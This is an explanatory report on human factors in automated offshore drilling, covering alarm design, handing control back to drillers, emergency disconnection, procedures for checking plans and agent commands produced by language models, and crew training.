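The simplest way to detect a conflict is to have the programs estimate the same quantity. Suppose program A puts the pressure at the bottom of the well at 410 bar, with an uncertainty of 3, and program B puts it at 422, with an uncertainty of 4. If their errors are independent:

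combined uncertainty = √(3² + 4²) = 5 bar

The estimates are 12 bar apart, or 2.4 times the combined uncertainty. A rule that flags gaps above twice the uncertainty would catch this one. If the errors follow a bell curve, chance alone would produce a gap above that threshold about 5% of the time, so the rule could wait until the gap has lasted a minute or two. It would miss a fault that both programs share, such as a bad reading from the same gauge.

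The flag should show what the disagreement affects. With a fracture limit of 425 bar, program A's estimate leaves plenty of room to pump faster, while program B's leaves almost none. The driller needs to see both estimates, which one the rig is using, and what will happen until someone resolves the difference. A sensible default would be to block any increase in pump rate while the crew checks both estimates against a pressure gauge near the bit. The operating company and contractor should agree on such defaults before drilling, because a busy driller can't easily judge between two suppliers' models.

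Halliburton's orchestrator, a program that coordinates the others, draws a map of the safe combinations of settings from each program's advice, then merges the maps into one. It warns the driller when a setting approaches the edge of the safe area, and the driller can choose which goals have priority. Halliburton tried it on two wells off Norway that were completed in July 2024. In shadow mode, the driller didn't see the recommendations. In advisory mode, the driller had to approve each change. In active mode, the orchestrator sent its settings directly to the rig unless the driller took over.

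Whitfield reports that the companies exchanged data consistently throughout the trial. That exchange is necessary, but it does not show whether drillers understood the merged map or noticed when it was wrong. Merging can also hide a conflict, because two programs may disagree about half the map and still leave a safe area in the middle. The driller should be able to open the separate maps, and should get an immediate warning if those maps share no safe area.

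IADC describes a trial on a real test rig in which several advisory programs that weren't designed for one another worked together through a shared interface, the DWIS framework. But when several programs send different settings for functions that protect the well, DWIS leaves the rig's control system to decide what to do. A company buying such a control system should therefore ask how it makes that decision and what the driller will see.

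### Alarms

People stop noticing a sound they hear constantly, and too many sounds at once can overwhelm them. Kvalo and colleagues recommend combining sound and light, with different pitches and tones for different alarms. They also recommend using the same signals across organisations so that people who change rigs don't misread them.

Two documents guide alarm design in the process industries: EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users, and IEC 62682, an international standard. Both reserve alarms for conditions that need a timely response from a person. By that test, the driller should get an alarm when flow is rising with the pumps off, but only an on-screen message when software has reduced weight on bit. EEMUA 191 also suggests that an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes is likely to be manageable in normal operation.

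A low alarm rate does not make alarms believable, however. Suppose a kick detector gives one false alarm a day, the well has one real kick every 100 days, and the detector catches 95% of kicks. In 100 days it gives 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 real ones:

share of alarms that are real = 0.95 ÷ (100 + 0.95) = 0.94%, or about 1 in 106

This detector easily meets the guideline on alarm rates, and a supplier could truthfully advertise it as 95% sensitive. But over 200 shifts of 12 hours, a driller would hear about 100 false alarms and could expect one real kick. The driller would learn from experience that the alarm is almost always false. Saghafian and colleagues likewise warn that too many false alarms can make people complacent.

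The driller should still check every alarm, because a missed kick can kill people. If each check takes ten minutes, the crew spends about 18 hours on checks for every kick the detector finds. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend on preventing a blowout, but it is hard to take the hundredth check as seriously as the first, especially when a bonus depends on speed.

Catching more kicks would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. If the detector caught 99% of kicks, about 1 alarm in 102 would be real. Cutting false alarms from one a day to one every ten days would raise the share to about 1 in 12. Designers could do this by requiring a bigger change in flow before the alarm sounds, but the crew would then learn of real kicks later.

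Another option is to require a second sign, such as a rising level in the mud tanks. Suppose this sign accompanies 95% of the kicks that the detector catches and only 5% of the false alarms. In 100 days there would be five false alarms and 0.90 real ones, so about 1 in 6.5 would be real. However, the system would miss about 10% of kicks instead of 5%, and might have to wait for the second sign before sounding the alarm. Designers can mostly avoid these drawbacks by having the system give a quiet alert and show a chart of the flow at the first sign, then sound a loud alarm when the second appears. The quiet alert would still be wrong most of the time, but the driller would only need to look at the chart.

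Many false alarms come from predictable events. When the pumps stop, for example, mud keeps draining from the surface pipes and can set off the alarm. Switching off the alarm during every connection would prevent this, but would leave the crew without a warning when the loss of friction pressure makes a kick more likely. A safer design compares the flow with earlier connections on the same well and sounds the alarm if the flow lasts longer or returns more mud than usual. The crew can then record whether each alarm was real, and engineers can use those records to adjust the detector.

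## Handing control back to the driller

A driller who responds to a believable alarm may have to take over machines that software has controlled for hours. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is hard in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to program and leave the rest to a person. That person therefore gets the hardest problems, with little recent practice and little idea of what the process has been doing.

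### Losing track and losing practice

People who watch automation instead of working the controls are said to be "out of the loop". Hogenboom, Rokseth and colleagues explain in *Human Reliability and the Impact of Control Function Allocation* that this weakens people's understanding of what is happening and their ability to predict what comes next. More reliable software can make this worse because people check it less. Saghafian and colleagues note that Mica Endsley calls this the automation conundrum. If an operating company halves the number of failures, its drillers may handle each remaining failure less well.

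Drillers also lose skill when software makes their decisions, because they get less practice. For every stand (a length of pipe made up of several joints), the driller has to make a series of small judgements, such as whether to bring the pumps up in one step or several, whether to rotate the string early to help break the gelled mud, and whether to clean the hole before the next connection. Cayeux and colleagues call this work "closer to handcrafting than to plant manufacturing".

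Automatic fault recovery also gives drillers less practice at dealing with trouble. Helmerich & Payne's *Recovery Control Closing the Loop in Automated Control Systems* reports that the contractor's software detected stalls of the downhole motor faster than drillers did in nearly all cases. The company says this frees drillers from watching differential pressure. That helps while the software works, but drillers may be slower to spot a stall when it fails.

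Bainbridge suggested that people control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. On a rig, the driller could restart the pumps by hand after one connection per shift, with the safe operating envelope still switched on. This would maintain the driller's feel for that particular well, which a simulator cannot fully provide. Drillers would still need simulator training for rare emergencies. The operating company would have to accept a few slower connections and make sure they did not reduce the crew's bonus.

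Even a well-practised driller may have to take over at a bad moment. Hogenboom and colleagues point out that when people have to recover a situation, the automated system has usually failed in some way, so they may no longer be able to trust its decisions. The driller then has to work out what is wrong with the well and with the software at the same time.

### Safe mode management

Cayeux and colleagues designed their handover for a driller whose situation awareness may be very low. Safe mode management puts the well in a temporarily safe state while control passes from software to the driller. Rodica Mihai, one of the designers, told Havtil that the method avoids both an abrupt shutdown and leaving everything to the person. It works in five steps:

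1. A failure triggers the safe mode. Typical triggers are lost communication, broken hardware and an automatic recovery that has not worked.
2. One software module, which monitors the process continuously, supplies the context, such as whether the bit is on the bottom and whether the pumps are running.
3. A second module chooses actions that suit this context and should not immediately make conditions in the well worse.
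4. The rig holds the safe state while the driller works out what has happened.
5. The driller takes over the machines and decides what to do next.

Like the automatic fault responses, the safe mode runs in the rig's own control system. Its weak point is its reliance on context from the first module, which may be wrong if the broken hardware is a flow meter. The second module may then choose the wrong action. Engineers should therefore include the safe mode in their tests with faulty sensors.

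The patent document *Automated drilling controller including safety logic* describes a simpler safeguard, a switch that disconnects the drilling algorithms from the rig's controls when communication with them fails. This stops the algorithms from sending further commands, but someone or something still has to decide what the pumps and drill string should do.

### Why stopping everything can be unsafe

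A well keeps changing after all the machines stop, so stopping them is not necessarily safe. The mud gels within a few seconds, according to JPT, and the gel then strengthens, so the longer the driller takes to understand the problem, the more carefully the pumps have to be restarted.

The string can also stick if it stays still in open hole, the part of the well without casing. Mud pressure is normally higher than the pressure in the rock, so it can push the pipe into the wall and hold it there. Hanging the string from the rig floor creates a further danger on a floating rig, because the waves then move the string up and down, alternately swabbing and surging the well.

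Stopping the pumps is most dangerous when friction from pumping helps to hold back formation fluid. Suppose, using invented figures, that the pore pressure is 400 bar, the still mud exerts 394 bar and pumping adds 12 bar:

pumps on: 394 + 12 = 406 bar, which is 6 bar above the pore pressure

pumps off: 394 bar, which is 6 bar below it

On a managed pressure well, the choke would have to add more than 6 bar of back pressure as the pumps stopped. A stop button that halts the pumps but leaves the choke open would cause a kick.

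The right safe state therefore depends on what the rig was doing. These are only examples, and engineers would have to calculate the limits for their own well.

| Situation | Possible safe state | What limits how long it can last |
|---|---|---|
| Normal drilling; link to remote software lost | Lift the bit off the bottom; keep pumping and rotating steadily | Mud and pipe may wear away the hole at one depth |
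| Cuttings block the annulus | Reduce the pump rate to one the well can take, or stop the pumps | Cuttings settle and the string may stick |
| Connection; pumps already off | Keep the pumps off until the driller approves a restart | Mud gels and the string may stick |
| Managed pressure drilling; pumps fail | Close the choke enough to replace the lost friction | Pressure may drift as the mud changes temperature or leaks |

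None of these states is safe indefinitely. Cayeux and colleagues say only that the safe state must last "for a certain amount of time", so engineers have to work out how long the driller needs.

### How long a takeover takes

Saghafian and colleagues cite a review of automated driving for the claim that people often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking control. This widely repeated figure probably comes from an experiment that tested the use of voice commands rather than taking control. In *Talking to your car can drive you to distraction*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2016) asked 257 people to drive ordinary cars around Salt Lake City while using voice commands to make calls and tune the radio. The drivers also pressed a switch whenever a small light flashed. Their reactions to the light remained measurably slower for up to 27 seconds after a voice command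 ended.

These people were already driving, so the experiment measured lingering distraction, not the time needed to take over from automation. Studies of actual takeovers give shorter times. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports an average of 2.72 seconds between a request to take over and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. But a first movement of the wheel does not prove that the driver understands the situation. A driver can also see the road, whereas a driller has to infer what is happening thousands of feet down.

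The closest comparable time from a control room is much longer. Bainbridge noted that people who ran industrial plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. This habit suggests that understanding a slow process can take minutes, although it is not a measurement of the shortest possible takeover.

The difference matters during a kick. Suppose fluid enters the well at a constant 300 litres a minute. In 27 seconds the well takes in another 135 litres, and in five minutes another 1,500 litres, or 1.5 cubic metres. If the alarm sounds at 800 litres and the preventer takes 45 seconds to close, the totals are:

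27-second takeover: 800 + 135 + 225 = 1,160 litres

five-minute takeover: 800 + 1,500 + 225 = 2,525 litres

The slower response more than doubles the size of the kick, and a real inflow may speed up as gas lightens the mud column. This is another reason to let the driller close the well first and work out the cause afterwards.

For problems that a safe state can hold, average takeover times are a poor guide. Liang and colleagues found that takeover times in cars are unevenly spread, with some drivers taking much longer than average. They propose setting the time available by prediction:

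time available = predicted takeover time + a safety buffer

They also found that too much time can make takeovers worse, for example because drivers treat a very early request as a false alarm. On a well, extra time also leaves the hole without normal drilling and cleaning. An operating company could time its own drillers on realistic faults, then choose a safe state that lasts long enough for the slower drillers.

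### Emergency disconnection of a floating rig

On some floating rigs, the crew may have less than a minute to respond if the rig starts to move away from the well. These rigs have no anchors and stay above the well by dynamic positioning, in which computers control thrusters. A wide pipe called a riser connects the rig to the blowout preventer on the seabed. The rig may drift off if the thrusters lose power, or the thrusters may drive it off if the control system fails. Either can break the riser or damage the well.

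The last resort is emergency disconnection. Pressing a button starts an automatic sequence that cuts the drill string, seals the well and releases the riser. The sequence can take about 40 seconds. An unnecessary disconnection is expensive because the crew has to reconnect the riser and recover the cut pipe.

Hogenboom and colleagues estimate that when a vessel loses position during operations such as drilling, people often have 30 to 60 seconds to intervene. In that time they have to notice the movement, diagnose the problem and decide what to do. They rarely get to practise on a real loss of position. The researchers cite a rate of 2.9 losses per 100,000 hours for vessels with backup positioning equipment, so an officer who spent 2,000 hours a year at the controls would see one about every 17 years.

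The same paper uses a method of estimating human error that starts with a 1% chance of a mistake in each task and multiplies it for difficult conditions. Short response times usually multiply it by 10 or 50, and the stress of a serious threat by 5 or 25. Even the lower figures give:

0.01 × 10 × 5 = 0.5, or a 50% chance of error

This comes from analysts' ratings rather than counts of mistakes on rigs, and good training could lower it. It is still a strong reason not to rely on one person's quick decision.

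Alarms may not help much. The Nautical Institute's *Are DPOs overconfident in the technology?* describes a simulated tanker drive-off in which 12 related alarms sounded in the 2 minutes and 44 seconds between the failure and the collision, or about one every 14 seconds. The article warns that there is often no time to learn what the alarms mean.

### Manual, advised and automatic activation

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rig drifts at a steady 0.5 metres a second and will damage the well once it is 50 metres out of position. If disconnection takes 40 seconds, the rig moves another 20 metres during the sequence:

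latest point to start = 50 − (0.5 × 40) = 30 metres

With manual activation, a person who needs 30 seconds to notice and decide must begin when the rig is only 15 metres off position. The thrusters might still bring the rig back from that distance, so it is tempting to wait.

With advised activation, software recommends disconnection and a person confirms it. The person can notice the problem sooner but still has to judge whether the advice is right. The Nautical Institute reports that a tanker's drive-off alarm can also sound when the position readings jump but the vessel has not moved.

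Automatic activation can wait until 30 metres and then start at once. It also spares the crew from justifying an expensive decision made in seconds. However, it depends on the calculated position, so if the position data are late or wrong, the system may disconnect a rig that is still in place or fail to disconnect one that has moved. A person comparing several position readings might notice the error.

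The preventer cannot cut every tool or every size of casing, so its contents also matter. The driller knows what is inside it, and the positioning officer knows where the rig is. Automatic activation makes most sense in shallow water, where the rig can move only a short distance before it damages the well. Both should still have a button, and they should agree on a different plan before lowering anything the preventer cannot cut.

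Automatic recovery can also lead people to wait too long before acting. The International Marine Contractors Association's *Case Study* (2023) describes an offshore construction vessel that lost all electrical power. In regular tests, automatic recovery had commonly brought all six thrusters back within 25 to 30 seconds, but it failed in the real blackout. A drilling rig crew with 30 to 60 seconds to respond could use up half or all of that time waiting for such a recovery.

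### Signs of a bad handover design

A company can look for several weaknesses before anything goes wrong, including a screen that shows "manual" without showing whether the driller or software controls each machine. Hogenboom and colleagues describe distinct modes in dynamic positioning: the officer can set the overall force with a joystick and let software divide it among the thrusters, or control each thruster with its own lever. Similarly, a driller may take over the pumps while software still moves the string. The screen should show this division of control and whether the safe operating envelope still limits the driller's commands.

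The physical controls need to be just as clear. *The Drill Down, Issue #7*, from the U.S. Coast Guard, describes a near-miss in the Gulf of Mexico on a drillship whose crew had shut in a kick and begun circulating it out. During seemingly simple thruster maintenance, the ship lost position and came within five feet of "yellow" status, the warning level. The Coast Guard blamed buttons that were too close together and the number of alarms the positioning officer received.

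Confusion over who has control can waste the time that a safe state provides. If a remote engineer and the driller both believe they have control, they may send conflicting commands, and if each thinks the other has it, both may fail to act. The driller should have control until they explicitly give it back. When a lost connection returns, the software should therefore wait for the driller's permission before sending new set-points.

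A handover that nobody has rehearsed is another warning sign. Havtil's *Guide for ICT security exercises* includes an exercise on lost communication. Havtil commissioned the exercises after its audits found little or no ICT security training for industrial control systems. For dynamic positioning, IMCA's *Action required during a drive off from position* asks how quickly a crew would recognise a "red" situation, the most serious level, and whether people know they can stop a thruster with its emergency stop. A drilling crew could rehearse a handover by disconnecting the remote software during a quiet period and timing how long the driller takes to explain the state of the well.

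The time the driller needs should be compared with how long the safe state lasts. If the driller needs eight minutes and the string may stick after five, the design has failed even if every component worked. The screen should count down the time left and show what the rig will do when that time runs out. For example, the rig could start moving the string slowly within safe limits, which would give the driller longer to work out the problem.

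## Checking plans and advice from language models

A driller who takes over from software still works from the written plan for the well, and language models now help people write these plans. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to respond in writing to questions and instructions. In drilling, most systems built on these models give text to a person, but a few can also send requests to the software that runs the rig.

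### What language models do in drilling

Language models are often used to search the records of past wells. Whiteside (2024), in *AI-enabled large language model speeds up wells data retrieval*, describes a chatbot built by the software firm Intellicess and the oil company Apache that searches documents on more than 200 wells and answers from what it retrieves. An engineer can ask what happened the last time pipe got stuck in the region and get a text answer with citations. Michael Yi of Intellicess still tells users to ask themselves whether each answer is realistic.

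*TADI* (Lu, 2026) describes a system that lets a language model decide what to look up. The system searches 1,759 daily drilling reports and other records from Equinor's Volve field in the North Sea, taking up to ten steps per question. Twelve fixed programs do the specialised analysis, such as adding up lost time by cause, so the model mainly chooses which program to use. These programs can read the database but not change it, and a person receives the answer as text.

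Other systems draft documents. ID3 Reporting, for example, writes daily drilling reports (Drilling Contractor, 2026). A fixed algorithm first divides the sensor data into activities, which the system then describes in text. Milos Milosevic of Halliburton told Laursen (2024, *AI & Offshore Energy*) that the company uses language software to read experts' notes from earlier wells and suggest design features for new ones. Neither tool controls machines, but crews and other software may act on what they write.

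SLB's *GenAI Agents in Drilling Process Orchestration* describes a demonstrator agent that can send requests to the rig. An agent is a model that plans a step, acts, observes the result and plans again until it reaches a goal. A person types an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent sends requests to DrillOps Automate, SLB's drilling automation software, or prompts a person to act. SLB also sells an assistant called Tela, whose agents can work with people or autonomously, according to Oil Review Middle East's *SLB launches agentic AI assistant*. These agents follow a loop that includes a step called "act", which could mean anything from updating a workflow to changing a set-point, so a buyer should ask which actions Tela can take on a particular rig.

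### Measured accuracy

*PetroBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) tested eight language models on 1,200 petroleum engineering questions. On 100 multiple-choice questions about drilling, the best model, Kimi-K2.5, got 65 right. On 100 true/false questions about drilling, the best was Gemini-3-Pro, with 81 right.

Grok-4.2 tied for the highest mark on written answers about drilling, with 8.17 out of 10, but got only 11 of the multiple-choice questions right. Random guessing among four options would score about 25, so lack of knowledge alone cannot explain the 11. Wang and colleagues think the model analysed the wrong options too deeply. The marking of the written answers also helps to explain the gap, because two other language models did most of it and accuracy counted for only 40% of the mark. Much of the rest went to conciseness, logic and relevance.

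Leading developers have since released newer models, which may do better. The test also provides little evidence of how well models handle planning calculations, because only 19 of its 300 short-answer questions involved any.

### How a wrong mud weight reaches the rig

In the third scenario by Mihai and colleagues at NORCE, a planning tool built on a language model produces a plan with errors, and people misuse it because they do not understand the model's limitations. Havtil only outlines the scenario, so the details below are invented.

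An engineer asks the tool to draft the plan for the next section of a well. The reservoir is 10,000 feet below the surface, but the hole slants, so the bit will have drilled 10,800 feet to get there. The pore pressure is 6,500 pounds per square inch (psi) and the fracture pressure is 7,300. The company wants the mud to be 0.5 pounds per gallon heavier than the weight that would just balance the pore pressure. Only vertical depth matters for this calculation, but the tool uses the length of the hole:

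correct mud weight: 6,500 ÷ (0.052 × 10,000) + 0.5 = 13.0 pounds per gallon

mud weight in the draft: 6,500 ÷ (0.052 × 10,800) + 0.5 = 12.1 pounds per gallon

The lighter mud exerts 6,292 psi at the reservoir when it is still, 208 psi below the pore pressure. If friction from pumping adds 250 psi, the total is 6,542 psi, just above the pore pressure, so the well seems normal until the pumps stop for a connection.

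The error could reach the rig in five steps:

1. The tool writes that 12.1 pounds per gallon gives the required margin, and repeats the figure in the mud order and the summary. The documents agree because they share the same mistake.
2. The engineer assumes that the tool used the company's pressure software, because its answers about past wells have been good. In fact, the model worked out the figure itself.
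3. A manager with several plans to approve that day finds this one clear and consistent, and signs it.
4. An engineer copies the draft's pore pressure figure, equivalent to 11.6 pounds per gallon, into the safe operating envelope. The envelope now calculates a margin of 260 psi that does not exist.
5. The crew mixes the mud, drills into the reservoir and stops the pumps. The well kicks.

A separate calculation before step 3 would stop the error most easily. The crew's mud specialist might also catch it if nearby wells needed 13-pound mud. Limits on pump and winch commands would probably not catch it, because the commands are ordinary and the fault is in the mud. Kick detection that does not depend on the plan could limit the harm, but only after fluid had entered the well.

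### Why errors in text are easy to miss

A driller supervising a machine can compare its behaviour with readings from the well. A manager approving a plan for an undrilled section has no such readings and may judge the plan by how well it is written. Markussen and colleagues warn that the realistic language of generated plans can make people more inclined to agree with them than to examine them critically. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) support this concern with studies from outside drilling, in which people took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

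Omissions are harder to spot than false statements because there is no sentence to question. In *HARNESS* (2025), which covers high-risk work at US Department of Energy sites, GPT-4 graded 20 AI-written risk reports against the work plans. The reports averaged 5 out of 5 for accuracy but only 3 for completeness. This is weak evidence, since one model graded 20 reports, but it shows how a report can contain nothing false and still leave out a hazard.

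In drilling, the missing item could be a record of a kick in a neighbouring well. Lu found that well names appear in three incompatible formats in the Volve records, and had to convert them all to one. A tool that skipped this step could miss half a well's history and report no kicks nearby.

Habit also weakens review. According to Havtil's *On human terms*, most Equinor employees use language models for office work such as translation and presentations, while the company develops separate AI tools for industrial jobs. Errors in a presentation seldom hurt anyone, so people can get used to overlooking them. Markussen and colleagues fear that employees will carry this habit into high-risk work. Reviewers also become less attentive when they are asked for approval often, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

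People can also have more text to check than they have time for. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. They report that the work of checking AI output was growing faster than people's capacity to do it. None of the interviewees worked in drilling, though one was a consultant on underwater vehicles for the energy industry. Another, who develops crew-planning software for airlines, described the "8 out of 10 correct" problem, in which most outputs are right but nobody knows which ones are wrong.

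Even a far more accurate model would leave this problem in a long plan. If a plan contains 200 figures and each has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one error = 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%

Drilling companies are giving engineers more rigs to watch. ADNOC's AI-enabled operations centre lets each engineer support two to three times as many rigs, according to Ocean News' *ADNOC & SLB Deploy AI Drilling Platform Across 120-Plus Rigs*. The platform also saves engineers work, so this need not harm oversight, but it would if the extra rigs took up the time engineers need for careful checking.

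None of these works measured how often drilling engineers miss errors in generated plans. The case for a formal check is based on expert judgement, evidence from other fields and the possible consequences of a single wrong figure.

### A checking procedure

The reviewer should form a view before opening the draft. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people are more likely to agree with an AI system's answer if they see it before reaching their own. In the example, the reviewer would look at the pressure forecast and the neighbouring wells, then write down an expected mud weight of 12.8 to 13.2 pounds per gallon. They would then notice that the draft's 12.1 is below that range. The note needs only a few lines on the figures that, if wrong, could cause a kick, a fracture or a stuck pipe.

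Next, an engineer should recompute those figures with independent engineering software, starting from the original data. If the engineer entered the draft's pore pressure of 11.6 pounds per gallon, the software would add 0.5 and reproduce the draft's wrong answer. Entering 6,500 psi and the surveyed path of the well would give 13.0. NORCE has developed DrillOpPlan, a program that evaluates the risks of drilling plans, and has used it to analyse a North Sea well after drilling. Such a program could check more than one number at a time, as long as its inputs did not come from the draft.

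A language model is a poor check on its own plan because it may confuse the two depths again. A telecoms architect told Bosch and colleagues that AI-generated code and the AI-generated safeguards around it need to be separate, much as developers should not be the only people to test their own code. A different model might notice a missing hazard, but ordinary calculation software is a better check on arithmetic.

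The reviewer should then trace each important claim to its source and read the passage, since a real citation may not support the sentence it follows. Lu's system warns users when an answer lacks measurements or quotations from the daily reports. This warning is useful, but it cannot show that the conclusion follows from the evidence. To check the claim that no nearby well had kicked, the reviewer would list the nearby wells from a map, search for each under all its names and read the reports for the same depths. A standard list of hazards that every plan must address would help catch other omissions.

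Finally, someone should log every change, with the old and new values, the reason and the person who approved it, and repeat every calculation that the change affects. Correcting the mud weight solves one problem but uses up much of the pressure window:

pressure with pumps on, 12.1-pound mud: 6,292 + 250 = 6,542 psi, which is 758 psi below the fracture pressure

pressure with pumps on, 13.0-pound mud: 6,760 + 250 = 7,010 psi, which is 290 psi below it

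When the pore pressure in a plan is corrected, the planned pump rates and pipe speeds may no longer be safe, and the safe operating envelope must also be updated with the correct value. Editing the approved text is safer than having the model rewrite it. Markussen and colleagues note that some AI systems give different results from the same input, so a new draft could fix the mud weight but change the casing depth. If the team generates a new draft, software should mark every difference for the reviewer.

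Managers can test whether people follow the procedure by planting a known error in an occasional draft, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for AI output in general. They must remove the error before the plan leaves the office. They could also check whether approval times get shorter while the plans stay the same length.

### When an instruction becomes a command

When an agent can send requests to the rig, someone also needs to check how it has interpreted the user's instructions. In one of SLB's examples, the user tells the agent to increase weight on bit by 20% after 2,000 feet, and by a further 10% if the drilling speed drops below 50 feet an hour. If the weight starts at 20,000 pounds, the first increase brings it to 24,000 and the second to 26,400. But the agent keeps observing and acting, and the instruction is unclear about whether it should add another 10% each time it finds that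 drilling is still slow. Three 10% increases would bring the weight to about 31,900 pounds. If drilling had slowed because the bit was worn, the extra weight could make the problem worse.

The driller should therefore approve the commands the agent has worked out, with their values and stopping conditions, as well as the original sentence. In this case the plan might read, "Increase once to 26,400 pounds, then ask." The agent can also add steps. When SLB's team told it to drill while the bit was too far up the hole, it added a step to lower the string first. That was sensible, but lowering the string changes the pressure in the well, so the driller should see the added step too.

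The limits the driller has entered can block some bad requests. For example, a cap of 30,000 pounds would block the third 10% increase, but not the second, which brings the weight to about 29,000 pounds. IADC (2026) also lists timeouts and limits based on tool manufacturers' specifications among the safety protocols between rigs and cloud software. Limits can stop commands that would endanger the equipment, but they don't catch commands that are safe for the equipment and wrong for the well.

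SLB's agent also stores users' corrections as "facts" and keeps code that has worked, so that it can reuse both. A correction that suited hard rock on one well could therefore affect the next well, where nobody has approved it. The change log should also cover this memory, and the operating company should review the stored facts and code before the agent starts work on another well.

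## Training and staffing the crew and the remote centre

Drillers can question a command or take over a machine only if they know how the software behaves and have time to watch it. That depends on how well the designers understood drillers' work, whom the company trained, and how many rigs each engineer in the remote centre has to follow.

### Bringing drillers into the design

ISO 11064, an international standard for control centres, divides a design project into five phases: clarifying the purpose, analysing what the system must do, concept design, detailed design, and feedback from operation (Sætren, 2014, *Effects of insufficient human factors focus in a design phase*). It calls for user participation and for task analysis at every stage. Task analysis means listing the physical and mental steps of a job. For a connection, the list would include what the driller checks before restarting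 the pumps, who else touches a valve, and what happens if someone does a step too early.

*A Study of a Technological Development Process* (Sætren, Hogenboom and Laumann, 2016) examined an offshore project in which three companies developed automated drilling equipment together. The researchers interviewed seven people from the companies. The engineers had tested the equipment's reliability thoroughly, but nobody had analysed how people would operate it. One interviewee replied "If they had what?" when the researchers asked whether the people behind the hazard review had skills in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and make mistakes.

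The developers thought they had involved users throughout. A driller attended an early safety workshop, but the subcontractor designing the driller's screen did not. Drillers also helped write the procedures, but only after the product was complete. The finished screen gave no warning when someone entered abnormal values, and one developer called its user-friendliness "very poor". Drillers therefore need to meet the people designing their screens while the design can still change.

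The project also defined its users too narrowly. Its documents listed mainly the contractor's specialists and, to some extent, the drillers, but not the rest of the crew. A crew member later opened a valve. This would have been correct in conventional drilling, but it shut down the new system. "We could have lost the well," one interviewee said. A task analysis covering everyone who handled the equipment might have revealed this danger in time to redesign the valve or train the crew.

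Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective*, found similar problems in two projects studied for Norway's offshore safety regulator. They interviewed 27 professionals from the operating company, the rig, suppliers and service companies, along with human factors specialists. Both projects involved decision support and partly automated control, and one also put robots on the drill floor. The specialists said projects often bring them in for the last 10% of the work, which leaves little room to change the basic design.

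Interviewees also described an earlier project whose developers built a pipe-handling robot without involving users enough. The drilling crew refused to use it, and the robot went back to shore.

One of the two projects involved users early, and its flexible budget made this easier. New needs kept emerging, and under a fixed-price contract each could have led to an argument over who would pay. Johnsen, Holen and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Automation and autonomous systems*, the wider study behind these interviews, that automation had generally succeeded where companies introduced it gradually, in well-defined areas and together with users.

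There is less evidence for particular design methods. Saghafian, Sætren and colleagues (2025) reviewed nine petroleum papers in *Human Factors and Design Principles for Safe Remote Operations*. They recommend involving the right experts early, writing down users' needs before design begins, and testing the system on a simulator with deliberate faults. But they found little empirical evidence on specific measures, and Sætren, Hogenboom and Laumann say it is an open question whether projects that include human factors analyses are safer. The evidence for involving experts early comes mostly from projects that went wrong without it.

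### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers call the job that designers and managers picture "work as imagined" and what the crew does "work as done". Holen and colleagues found a gap between the two, with crews sometimes switching off automated systems that were fully adequate for the operation. Interviewees linked this to low confidence and to difficulty understanding what the systems were doing and how they made their calculations.

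Some of the confusion came from how companies bought equipment. One supplier made the screens in the driller's cabin, another the automated process control and a third the robots, each with its own logic. Suppliers had commercial reasons not to share how their products worked. One project avoided much of this confusion by trying to use a single supplier. New systems also added new alarms, often without a budget to integrate them with the old ones. When a system reached its operating limits and switched itself off, the driller had to decide what to do next with a poor understanding of the situation.

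These interviews cannot show how often crews switched systems off or whether doing so made the wells less safe. Holen and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded what people said about their work, which may differ from what they did. Two projects are also a small sample, and people from different companies may blame one another.

Audits can check some of the same points against documents and equipment. In March 2022 Havtil, then called the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, visited the rig Askepott, where the contractor KCA Deutag was drilling for Equinor. According to its *Report after audit of Equinor and KCA Deutag Askepott Oseberg South* (2022), the crew switched to manual control when they doubted the system or when it was too slow to meet performance targets. They changed modes often but knew little about the risks of doing so. KCA Deutag had planned a human factors analysis and a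 measure to deal with these changes, but both were cancelled.

The written procedures were mostly checklists for setting up the software. They did not cover what the driller should monitor once it was running, and monitoring is the part of the job that automation changes most.

An earlier audit of the rig Transocean Enabler also found no agreement on who was responsible for a new digital record of the drill string's length (Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, *Report of an audit of technology development*, 2021). Before automation, one person had tracked the length in a spreadsheet. The crew later used both the spreadsheet and the digital record. If the two lengths differed, it would be unclear who had to find out which was right.

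Feedback after deployment could catch such problems before they spread. Equinor planned to evaluate the software used on Askepott after its first three mobile rigs in 2019, before installing it more widely. It never did so, and at least eight installations adopted the software. By contrast, Holen and colleagues found that one of the projects they studied had a dedicated team that visited the rigs to learn how crews used and understood the system. They also note that the petroleum industry has no established way to collect and analyse minor incidents with automated systems, so one rig's crew may have to rediscover a problem that another has already solved.

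These weaknesses have persisted. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF (2025) quotes an analysis by Bergh and colleagues (2024) that found too little attention to human factors in both development projects and operations. In December 2025, Havtil found that Vår Energi had relied on suppliers' own assessments and good experience elsewhere in the industry in deciding to adopt two automated drilling products. Experience on another rig may show that the software works, but the crew adopting it could still be unprepared to supervise it.

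### Too much trust before the first well

Crews can also trust a system too much. The doctoral thesis *Safety during changes* (Sætren, 2016) examines the introduction of the equipment with the valve problem, using 43 interviews and observations offshore and onshore. The crew accepted the new technology, which counts as success in much of the literature on managing change. But Sætren concluded that the crew's culture of asking too few questions contributed to a serious incident.

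Before the equipment arrived, crew members had said they were well trained and informed because its developers understood their work. Developers contradicted this in later interviews, and one admitted that before drilling began, "we knew little of that". The developers had relied on the customer to supply the information they needed, but the customer didn't know what they needed.

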